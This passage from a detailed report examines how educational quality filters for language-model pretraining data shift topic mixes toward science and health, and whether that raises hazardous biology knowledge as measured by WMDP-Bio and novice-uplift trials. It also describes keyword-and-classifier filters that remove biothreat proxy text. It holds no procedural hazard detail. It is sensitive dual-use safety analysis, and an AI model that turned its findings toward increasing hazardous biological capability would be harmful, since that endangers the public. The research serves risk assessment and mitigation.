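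Some researchers skip the trial and error and select text for a test directly. Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, trained a small model on general text, then trained a copy of it further on practice questions from eight multiple-choice tests. They scored each piece of web text x by how much more probable it was under the second model:

score(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_general(x)

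A model with 1.2 billion parameters matched one trained on 25 billion tokens of randomly chosen text after training on an eleventh as many tokens of the selected text.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a similar method that compares web pages with test questions. A program ranks 10 million pages by their similarity to each practice question, and a page's score is its best rank for any question. A fastText classifier then learns to recognise the top tenth of these pages and selects text from the whole corpus. The researchers built a separate filter for each of ten tests and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. These are five of the results:

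| Test the filter targeted | MMLU | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 78.6 | 50.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 48.1 | 81.1 | 58.4 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 47.6 | 80.6 | 57.6 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 28.7 | 74.1 | 61.5 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 27.0 | 75.3 | 60.5 |

When filters were aimed at science tests, the model scored nearly as well on MMLU as when the filter was aimed at MMLU itself. When they were aimed at common sense, it scored barely above chance. A developer who used ARC, a science test, and never looked at MMLU could end up with a similar filter. But the researchers didn't measure the topics of the selected text, so these results alone don't show that the better filters kept more science.

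### How much of MMLU is biomedical

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, lists the test's 57 subjects. Ten are clearly biomedical: anatomy, clinical knowledge, high school biology, college biology, college medicine, professional medicine, medical genetics, nutrition, human aging and virology. Human sexuality, which includes pregnancy and sexual differentiation, is a borderline case. Topics in the virology section include epidemiology, coronaviruses, retroviruses and herpesviruses.

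Ten of MMLU's 57 subjects, or about 18%, are biomedical. Another 16 are in the physical sciences, mathematics, computing or engineering, which brings the total for science and medicine to 26, or 46%. In the web text that Wettig and colleagues analysed, the science and health topics together made up less than 11%. A corpus that matched MMLU's subjects would therefore contain far more science and health text than the web does.

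Virology by itself has little influence on the choice of filter. If every subject counts equally, a filter that raised the virology score by 10 points would raise the MMLU average by only

10 / 57 ≈ 0.18 points

That is too small to notice in a comparison of small models. A 10-point rise in all ten biomedical subjects would add about 1.8 points, which could decide the comparison. So any pressure to keep pages about viruses comes mainly from their similarity to other pages that help with biology and medicine.

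### What FineWeb-Edu gained

To confirm the effect of the educational classifier, Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each. Using FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so the margin over guessing grew by half, from 8 points to 12.

The gains were mainly on tests of knowledge. When Wettig and colleagues applied FineWeb-Edu's classifier to their own corpus and trained 1-billion-parameter models, the score on ARC-Easy rose from 62.2 to 71.9, but scores on two common-sense tests fell, HellaSwag from 57.5 to 56.0 and PIQA from 71.3 to 69.9. Penedo and colleagues chose a threshold of 3 because of the same trade-off. With fewer common-sense tests in the average, they might well have chosen a stricter cutoff and produced an even more academic corpus.

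These 2024 and 2025 results come from models that are tiny by current standards, but filtering has also helped larger ones. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, DCLM's classifier raised the MMLU score from 54.6 to 63.1 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The model's HellaSwag score hardly changed (60.5 without the filter and 60.4 with it).

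Larger training runs seem to need looser filters, though. With the method that matches pages to test questions, the best share of text to keep was about 3% for a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and about 30% for a run of 10²³. At those settings, filtering can multiply a topic's share of the text by at most about 33 in the smaller run and 3.3 in the larger one. A developer who loosens the filter for a large model will therefore probably get a smaller shift towards science than small experiments suggest.

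### Working backwards from a test to a mix of topics

Wettig and colleagues estimated which mix of topics would be best for a particular test. They adapted a method called RegMix, which fits a statistical model to the results of many cheap training runs. They made 512 random mixes of their 24 topics and trained a model with only 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of each. They then measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to practice questions, after five worked examples:

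bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ pᵢ

Here B is the length of the correct answer in bytes, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the answer's i-th token. Lower values are better. Models this small would score close to chance if they had to choose an answer, so this measure detects differences that a percentage score would miss.

Next, they fitted a regression that predicts the result from the shares of the 24 topics. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. To test it, they fitted it without 50 of the mixes and compared its ranking of those mixes with the true ranking. The correlation was 0.89 for MMLU and 0.94 for HellaSwag, where 1 would be perfect. Finally, they searched for the mix with the best predicted result, limiting each topic to 6.5 times its original share so that the corpus would contain enough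 text to supply the mix. They repeated the procedure for formats.

The table compares the predicted mixes with the unfiltered corpus and the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier selected:

| Topic or format | Unfiltered | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both | FineWeb-Edu's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and Technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% | 15.8% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% | 7.1% | 14.3% |
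| Home and Hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 10.9% | 3.0% |
| Academic Writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% | 6.7% |

The best mix for MMLU has almost the same share of health text as FineWeb-Edu's selection, and even more science. Its science share is 6.4 times the original, almost at the cap, so the search might have gone higher without it. The best mix for HellaSwag reduces both science and health and has much more text about homes and hobbies. A page about arranging furniture is apparently more useful for HellaSwag than a clear page about cell biology, though most people would call the biology page better.

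When Wettig and colleagues optimised the mix for both tests together, science stayed at 25.5% but health fell to 7.1%, barely above its original share. The case for extra science therefore depends much less on the choice of test than the case for extra health does. Developers who weighted common sense as heavily as MMLU would have little reason to add health text.

FineWeb-Edu's selection and the MMLU mix have matching health shares and move 17 of the 24 topics in the same direction. But FineWeb-Edu's classifier increases the shares of religion, literature and education, all of which the MMLU mix reduces. These differences make sense because Penedo and colleagues wrote a rubric about teaching and used test scores to refine the filter, not to set the topics.

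The predictions held in 1-billion-parameter models trained on 29 billion tokens. The MMLU topic mix raised the MMLU score from 30.3 to 32.3 but lowered HellaSwag from 57.5 to 52.7. The HellaSwag topic mix raised HellaSwag to 60.1 and left MMLU nearly unchanged at 30.1.

### How much of the gain comes from the mix

A quality classifier changes the mix of text, but it also picks particular pages within each topic. To separate the two effects, Wettig and colleagues copied only the mix. They measured how much of each topic and format FineWeb-Edu's classifier had selected, then drew the same proportions at random from the unfiltered corpus. A model trained on this text gets FineWeb-Edu's share of health pages, but they are ordinary health pages. They did the same for DCLM:

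| Training text | MMLU | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 30.3 | 51.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu's topic mix | 32.5 | 52.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu's format mix | 32.8 | 52.5 |
| FineWeb-Edu's topic and format mix | 33.2 | 53.8 |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 34.3 | 54.2 |
| DCLM's topic and format mix | 32.0 | 52.8 |
| DCLM's classifier | 33.4 | 55.1 |

The share of the gain that copying recovers is

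(copied mix − unfiltered) / (classifier − unfiltered)

Copying FineWeb-Edu's mix recovers (33.2 − 30.3) / (34.3 − 30.3), or about 73%, of its MMLU gain and 84% of its average gain. Copying DCLM's mix recovers 56% of its MMLU gain but only 35% of its average gain, so most of DCLM's overall benefit comes from choosing better pages within each group.

Copying both the topics and the formats of FineWeb-Edu recovers 73% of its MMLU gain. Copying the topics alone recovers 55% and copying the formats alone recovers 63%, so the two effects overlap. Copying the topics adds 2.2 MMLU points by itself but only 0.4 points once the formats are copied too, and a difference that small could be partly noise. The classifier's preference for encyclopedic writing, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz demonstrated by rewriting pages, may therefore account for as much of the MMLU gain as its preference for science.

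The experiment could also understate the importance of subject matter. It uses only 24 topics, so a random sample of Health pages includes many advertisements for clinics and supplements. If FineWeb-Edu's classifier replaces these with explanations of diseases, the subject changes, but the experiment counts the improvement as better selection within Health.

The rest of the gain could come from several sources. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filters help mainly by removing poor text rather than by finding text that resembles the reference set. They also found that the highest-scoring web pages weren't always the most similar to the test questions.

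Quality filters may also favour leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a family of English and French models, compares how four classifiers rank benchmark questions among other documents. DCLM's classifier ranked them especially high, and FineWeb-Edu's also tended to favour them. If a developer keeps only the top-ranked 5% of the corpus, a leaked question that survives the filter becomes about 20 times as likely to appear in any given batch of training text.

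Leaked test questions probably don't explain most of FineWeb-Edu's MMLU gain, because copying the mix recovers nearly three-quarters of it without using the classifier to pick pages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* also reports that removing text that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average score only from 62.5 to 62.3. But that check used a different filter and would have missed reworded questions.

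### What it would cost to rebalance biology

Because the mix of topics and formats matters so much for FineWeb-Edu, a developer who restored each to its original share could lose much of the benefit on MMLU. With DCLM, the average score would probably fall less. But reducing only biology or health is a much narrower change, and one of Wettig and colleagues' experiments suggests it might lower scores only slightly.

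In one experiment, researchers set the mix of topics and formats in advance and used FineWeb-Edu's classifier only to choose the best pages within each group. The mix was optimised for both MMLU and HellaSwag, so it contained about half as much health text as the classifier would have selected freely (7.1% instead of 14.3%). The MMLU score hardly changed, from 34.3 to 34.2, while HellaSwag rose from 56.0 to 62.5 and the average over nine tests rose from 54.2 to 56.2.

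A developer could therefore probably halve the share of health text without lowering the overall MMLU score. But the same mix raised the target for science, which includes biology, from 15.8% to 25.5%. The model may have seen less medical advice but more biology, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer cut both.

An unchanged average could also hide a loss of biomedical knowledge. Suppose that scores in MMLU's ten biomedical subjects each fell by 5 points. An average rise of about 1.1 points in the other 47 subjects would cancel this out:

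(10 × 5) / 47 ≈ 1.1

Wettig and colleagues don't report separate biomedical scores, so a loss of this kind remains possible. Their models had only about 1.4 billion parameters, and they warn that the predicted mixes are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to other model sizes. Anyone adjusting the share of biology in training data would need to train models with different amounts of it and test them on biology separately.

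### The case against narrow filters

Critics argue that choosing filters this way makes corpora too narrow. Li and colleagues, who built CuraWeb, object to using one quality score at every stage because its bias accumulates and rare knowledge disappears. They also say that older cleaning rules delete technical pages. For example, a rule that discards pages with too little alphabetic text can remove mathematics along with gibberish. They loosened that rule and others, and exempted pages about mathematics, science and code from this cleaning stage. Their rules kept 87% of documents, compared with 33% under the traditional thresholds.

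Brandfonbrener and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which scores each text separately and so doesn't reward variety. If a hundred slightly different explanations of photosynthesis score well, the filter will keep them all. Removing duplicates beforehand helps, but it won't catch pages that explain the same thing in different words.

Optimising for a few tests can also make a model worse at others. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a filter aimed at ten standard tests produced the model with the best average on those tests, 66.5, compared with 64.8 for the model trained using DCLM's classifier. On 39 other tests, the first model scored 44.2, below the DCLM model's 46.3.

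In 2026, Li and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora and gave them ten tests:

| Corpus | Average of ten tests | MMLU | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 48.07 | 47.16 | 71.09 | 43.90 |
| DCLM | 46.25 | 39.15 | 71.63 | 41.80 |
| Nemotron-CC | 45.73 | 36.25 | 72.76 | 40.30 |
| Dolma 3 | 45.30 | 40.56 | 66.94 | 40.60 |
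| FineWeb-Edu | 44.26 | 28.02 | 67.16 | 44.20 |

CuraWeb had the highest average score and FineWeb-Edu had the lowest. After a trillion tokens, CuraWeb still led DCLM by about the same margin, 1.95 points. But MMLU alone accounts for half of CuraWeb's lead over FineWeb-Edu, and FineWeb-Edu's MMLU score is strangely low, since Penedo and colleagues got 37% from a model with little more than half as many parameters.

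The two teams probably scored the test in different ways. Small models often fail at multiple-choice questions because they haven't yet learned to pick an answer by its letter, even when they have some knowledge of the subject. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the smallest tested scale at which models trained on most corpora beat guessing on MMLU was 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens. The models in the CuraWeb comparison used less computation than that. The gap between 28 and 47 could therefore partly reflect which model had learned the format rather than differences in knowledge. FineWeb-Edu's model had the best score of the five on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science.

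The comparison also doesn't show that topic variety caused CuraWeb's success. DCLM's topics are spread slightly more evenly than CuraWeb's, yet the model trained on it did worse. CuraWeb's developers cleaned the text and removed duplicates differently from the developers of the other corpora, and either difference could have helped.

CuraWeb's final sampling step gives 60% of the weight to a page's scores for knowledge and usefulness and 40% to how different it is from other pages. The last two steps, which removed low-value pages and then sampled the rest, still made the corpus narrower. Its diversity, expressed as an equivalent number of equally common categories, fell from 21.4 to 19.6. The share of documents with a broad label for science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 19% to 34%, and health became the largest of the 26 categories. Li and colleagues tried sampling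 pages uniformly, but the resulting model did worse on their tests, so they kept the method that favoured science and health.

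## Does favouring educational text make a model more hazardous?

It may, but the likely effect on what a model knows is only a few percentage points, and nobody seems to have measured it directly. The case for concern is a chain of four premises:

1. The classifiers raise the share of biology in the training text.
2. The added text includes material that is relevant to hazards.
3. A model that sees more text on a subject retains more knowledge of it.
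4. That knowledge gives real help to someone who wants to cause harm.

The conclusion needs all four, and a small effect at any step limits the size of the final one.

### What the extra biology contains

In the experiment by Wettig and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu's classifier nearly quadrupled the share of science text and more than doubled the share of health text. DCLM's classifier raised both by less. Biology's share very probably rises too. Some of the text that passes these filters is relevant to hazards. O'Brien and colleagues found at least two terms from their list in 8.4% of the DCLM documents they scanned, although many of those documents were probably ordinary biology.

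One objection is that the extra text is harmless. FineWeb-Edu's rubric gives its top scores to school lessons, and books in any school library explain what a virus is and how a vaccine works. Training a model on more of these explanations does not help someone planning harm. If there is a danger, it comes from specialist text, and the classifier may have reduced the share of specialist text in the training data.

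The objection is probably right about school lessons, but the classifier also keeps other kinds of text, and the share of academic writing more than tripled in the same experiment. Basic text might also make specialist text easier to learn. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examined models trained further on documents containing new facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned a fact about a place or other named thing was how often the name had appeared in its original training data. The models learned almost nothing about things whose names were rare in that data.

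By analogy, a model trained on many simple pages about a virus might learn more from the few specialist papers that appear later in training. This is speculative, because learning facts about names differs from understanding a science, and even the gains for common names soon faded.

### From exposure to recall

The evidence that exposure increases recall is much stronger. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each of thousands of quiz questions, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

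People showed the opposite pattern and did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that models don't do worse on rare facts simply because those facts are harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the link by experiment. They deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on the full corpus on questions that had lost many documents. The two models did about equally well on questions that had lost only a few, because neither could answer many of those.

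Allen-Zhu and Li later studied recall under more controlled conditions, using artificial training text. According to *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), they found that models memorised facts almost perfectly after 1,000 exposures. They also found that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or about 1.75 gigabytes. Storing more about one subject may therefore leave less room for others, which would give an advantage to the subjects the filter favours.

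*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* describes a similar experiment with more natural text. The researchers planted invented facts in the training data of models with 360 million parameters and varied the number of repetitions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

Simple facts about viruses probably appear on far more than 1,000 pages of any large crawl, so on this curve doubling their share would add little. Extra exposure matters most for specialist facts, which may appear on only a few dozen pages, but those pages are less likely to score well on a school rubric. The classifiers may therefore add the most exposure to simple facts, where it makes the least difference. Suppose a specialist fact appears on 40 pages and the developer trains on a tenth of the corpus. A random tenth would contain the fact about 4 times. A filter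 that keeps the same amount of text might keep 8 of the 40 pages, which doubles the exposure, or only 2, which halves it.

A newer study allows a rough estimate of the size of the effect. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and accurate. They fitted this formula to the results of 16 models:

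quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants. The function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In a simpler straight-line fit, a tenfold increase in S raised quality by about 8 points out of 100.

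Kandpal and colleagues' figures for BLOOM imply about 10 points for each tenfold increase in documents. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on this scale, so the two studies give similar estimates:

| Study | Tenfold increase | Doubling | Quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues, quiz questions | 10 points | 3 points | 6 points |
| Smith and colleagues, scholarly references | 8 points | 2.4 points | 4.8 points |

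FineWeb-Edu's enrichment factors for health and science are about 2 to 4, so a gain of 2 to 6 points in recall is a reasonable guess. Model size matters more. In the Llama family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by about 22 points, so making a model only 1.6 times as large would help as much as quadrupling its exposure to the topic.

These are averages over many topics, and neither study covers virology specifically. Smith and colleagues counted published works because they couldn't inspect the training data. New papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones, so doubling how often the same facts appear might help more than the table suggests. The formula also implies that extra exposure helps most when recall accuracy is about 50%, and much less when it is very high or very low.

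Frequency only partly determines which facts a model learns. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts throughout training, found that models learned some facts that appeared 10 times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times. The models learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 training steps. If larger models behave the same way, the strictly filtered text of a final annealing stage could affect knowledge more than its volume suggests.

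### What a direct test would need

The obvious test is to train two otherwise identical models, one on filtered web text and one on unfiltered, and compare their scores on WMDP-Bio. No results of this kind appear to have been published for WMDP-Bio or for MMLU's virology section.

The closest comparisons use broader tests. In Wettig and colleagues' experiment, each classifier raised the MMLU score by 3 to 4 points. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on science than models trained on RefinedWeb, another web dataset, by 2.1 points at 240 million parameters and 2.5 points at a billion. Hugging Face didn't select FineWeb-Edu from RefinedWeb, so other differences between the datasets could have contributed. Results from small models can also fail to hold for larger ones. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller model scored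 5.0 points higher with FineWeb-Edu than with RefinedWeb, but the larger one scored 4.4 points lower.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of removing text. Their model trained on DCLM text scored 52.8% on WMDP-Bio, and one trained without the flagged documents scored 39.9%. Exposure therefore matters for this kind of knowledge, as it does for quiz questions. But both models learned from text that had passed DCLM's classifier, so the comparison doesn't show whether the classifier added to that knowledge.

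MMLU's virology section is a poor substitute for WMDP-Bio, even though the two overlap so much that O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their measure of harmless biology. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) lists virology among the five subjects with the most faulty questions. One version of Llama 3.1 ranked 16th on the full section and first when the faulty questions were excluded.

A direct test would also be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues needed a 6.9-billion-parameter model and 550 billion tokens to pass 50% on WMDP-Bio, and they had deliberately put extra scientific text in the annealing stage to raise the score. Their pretraining runs cost $476,000 in total. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two models that both score around 50% is

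√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,273) ≈ 2.0 percentage points

Random error could easily hide a real difference of 3 points. Researchers could reduce this error by comparing the models question by question and training several of each, but training more models costs more.

### What WMDP-Bio measures

WMDP-Bio has six categories of questions. One covers dual-use virology, and another covers bioweapons and bioterrorism. A third combines reverse genetics, which means studying genes by altering them and observing the effects, with methods that make gene editing easier. A fourth covers viral vectors, which are viruses researchers use to carry genes into cells, and a fifth covers enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are potential pandemic pathogens that someone has made more dangerous. The last, "expanding access", covers how such capabilities could spread to more people.

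Much of this is ordinary science, such as the viral vectors that some gene therapies depend on. The questions also test facts, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a real biological threat may require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using software tools.

The multiple-choice format inflates scores too. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options without the questions, and each chose correctly at least half the time. There were 405 questions, or 31.8% of the test, that all three got right. The model trained on DCLM text that had not been filtered for hazards scored 73.3% on those questions and 43.2% on the other 868.

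Teaching material contains many quizzes, so a model trained on text filtered for educational quality could become better at spotting plausible answers and score higher on WMDP-Bio without knowing any more about viruses. A fair comparison of quality filters would have to leave out the questions that models can answer by elimination.

### Whether models help novices

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) is closer to laboratory practice. It covers problems virologists meet when experiments go wrong, and it includes images. Answering a question correctly requires picking out every true statement in a list, so someone who marked five statements at random would succeed 1 time in 32, about 3%. According to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties.

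A model that does well alone may not help a person who knows little biology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices worked either with several leading models or with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They did better on nearly all the sets, which included the Virology Capabilities Test.

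The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use models. Only ten novices took the multiple-choice and written tests, so those results depend heavily on the individuals. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices contributed little and sometimes overruled correct answers.

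Models that help people answer questions may not help them succeed in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet with leading models. Over eight weeks, they attempted five practical tasks that together modelled work in reverse genetics. The models had no safety classifiers, so refusals were less of an obstacle than they would be for the public.

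The main result was negative, with four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completing the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models succeeded more often at cell culture (growing cells outside the body), at 68.8% compared with 55.3%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. They also got further, on average, through the stages of each task.

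So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Pooling the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

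In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans argued that wrong advice from the models was partly to blame for the weak result, which many people read as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge (know-how acquired by doing). One task began with planning that participants could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as passing this step, but Rodriguez and colleagues checked their notebooks and found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29.

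We can't know how many of the others would have succeeded with a better plan, and those who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results probably underestimate the help available now. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise warned in October 2026 against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard. These views aren't independent of the earlier findings, because staff at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio contributed to both articles as well as to the Virology Capabilities Test and the study by Zhang and colleagues.

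None of this research isolates the effect of quality filters. Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues compared people who had a model with people who didn't. Estimating the filter's effect would require comparing people who used a model trained on filtered text with people who used an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text. A filter could make a model more hazardous even if it added no virology, because a model that reasons and explains better is more useful to everyone, including someone with harmful aims. In that case, removing biology from the corpus wouldn't eliminate the added hazard.

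### The practical knowledge that filters discard

If novices mainly lack practical advice, a quality filter could even make a model safer. People often give such advice in forum threads and rough notes, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier nearly halves the share of comment sections in the data. A model trained on the remaining text might explain viruses well but be less helpful with laboratory problems. The extra biology text would then raise its exam scores without making it much more useful for causing harm.

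That could be true of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but it is less plausible for DCLM's, which increases the share of comment sections and question-and-answer forums. Formal publications also contain practical details, and both classifiers increase the share of academic writing. Some practical knowledge isn't in text at all. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Filtering text changes a model's training data, but anyone can still watch the videos. It is unknown whether the discarded pages contain more hazardous detail than their replacements, but a researcher could find out by running a hazard filter on samples of both.

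### Knowledge that a model can look up

The mix of text in pretraining might matter less now that many models can search the web for facts they never learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without hazardous biology could still use it when it appeared in their instructions. They also note that a person could search directly for information that is so easy to find, so the model adds little.

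Zhang and colleagues' results count against that last point. The novices without models could search the internet for hours and still did far worse than those with models. They apparently had less trouble finding pages than working out which ones mattered and what they meant. Some of the models could search too, so the study doesn't show how much of the help came from what the models had learned in training. But a model already trained in a field should be better at choosing search terms and recognising bad sources.

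Knowledge stored in a model is also harder to control than information it finds by searching. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its searches or block certain sources. If the company releases the model for download, it can't withdraw the copies or prevent people from modifying them, and what the model learned in pretraining remains available offline. The composition of the training text therefore matters for downloadable models even though search exists.

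### The same knowledge in medicine and defence

Virology is essential for developing vaccines, diagnosing infections and detecting outbreaks early, and defending against biological weapons draws on the same knowledge as using them. Far more people want this knowledge for these purposes than to cause harm. If educational classifiers make models better at biology, that could be a benefit. Removing biology from the training data could leave doctors and researchers worse off while barely slowing a determined attacker.

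There is a little evidence of such a loss from models that analyse proteins instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares models with 3 billion parameters trained with and without viral sequences. Both were then trained further on the same data, which included viral sequences. Each model's score is the correlation between its ranking of proteins and laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. The model first trained without viral sequences scored 0.063 lower on tests of viral proteins but only 0.010 lower on tests of other proteins. The gap on viral proteins has a 95% confidence interval of 0.033 to 0.097, but it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.12).

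This suggests that later training may not fully restore what a model missed in pretraining. But a gap in a protein model's predictions is very different from a gap in a chatbot's medical knowledge, so it is uncertain how much a language model would lose.

Knowledge of virology can increase both a model's benefits and its risks, so the benefits don't rule out a greater hazard. They do affect how developers should respond to that hazard. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get detailed answers that an anonymous user could not.

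This would work only for models that stay on a company's servers, and someone would have to decide whom to trust. A student or a doctor in a small clinic might find it harder to qualify than a researcher at a well-known institute. But most such students and doctors probably need the explanations of infection, immunity and vaccines that educational classifiers favour. A developer could keep those in the training data for everyone and restrict a much narrower body of specialist text.

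## Removing hazardous biology from a quality-filtered corpus

A developer can remove much of a model's biothreat proxy knowledge by running a hazard filter on text that a quality classifier has already selected. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues did this with DCLM text. Their filters cut the model's margin over guessing on WMDP-Bio by 40% to 50% and had little effect on general knowledge. The filters also discarded a great deal of harmless science, and much of the practical problem is reducing that loss.

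### The models and their training text

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, which differed only in how they had filtered the text. Pretraining used about 500 billion tokens of DCLM, or 410 million documents. The annealing stage used another 50 billion tokens:

| Source | Share of annealing tokens |
|---|---|
| DCLM pages not used in pretraining | 50.0% |
| Scientific papers | 22.9% |
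| Instructions with answers | 16.9% |
| Wikipedia | 7.4% |
| StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums | 2.8% |

O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens. Filtering left fewer documents, so the filtered models repeated a small part of their data to reach that total. A filtered model's lower score therefore can't be due to a shorter training run.

### The two-stage filter

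The first stage flags any document that contains at least two different keywords from a list of 6,178. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on biothreat proxy subjects and then to classify each term as relevant to biological risk or not. They kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in a collection that also included papers on general biology.

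A keyword list takes little compute to run but can't distinguish a research paper from a news story that uses the same words. In the second stage, a small text classifier scores each flagged document between 0 and 1. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were papers, so they had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other forms. They also added about 75,000 DCLM documents that Llama 3.3 had labelled.

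They combined the stages in several ways:

| Setting | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: keyword list only | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Milder: keyword list in pretraining, both stages in annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Loosest: both stages throughout, with a high classifier cutoff | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The milder setting removed a flagged document if any part of it scored above 0.0105, which is an extremely low cutoff. The loosest setting used a cutoff of 0.5. At that level, the classifier condemned only about one in nine of the DCLM documents that the keyword list had flagged:

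0.94% / 8.42% ≈ 11%

If the classifier was roughly right, the strict filter removed about eight harmless documents for every hazardous one. It deleted about 35 million documents from the pretraining text, while the loosest setting deleted fewer than 4 million. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with the loosest setting but published no WMDP-Bio score for it. That is unfortunate, because developers would most easily accept a filter that removes less than 1% of a corpus.

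### The effect on test scores

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with two versions of WMDP-Bio. The robust version leaves out questions that models can answer without reading them. For the other version, the researchers give the model each of the four options separately and check which one it assigns the highest probability.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, no options shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
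|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Keyword list | Keyword list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Keyword list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

(The scores on the robust version differ slightly between parts of the paper, by less than a point.)

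The strict filter (second row) lowered the robust score by 7.6 points. With 868 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences among the four filtered models are too small to rank them. When the options were hidden, every filtered model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Some of their remaining score on the robust version may therefore come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge.

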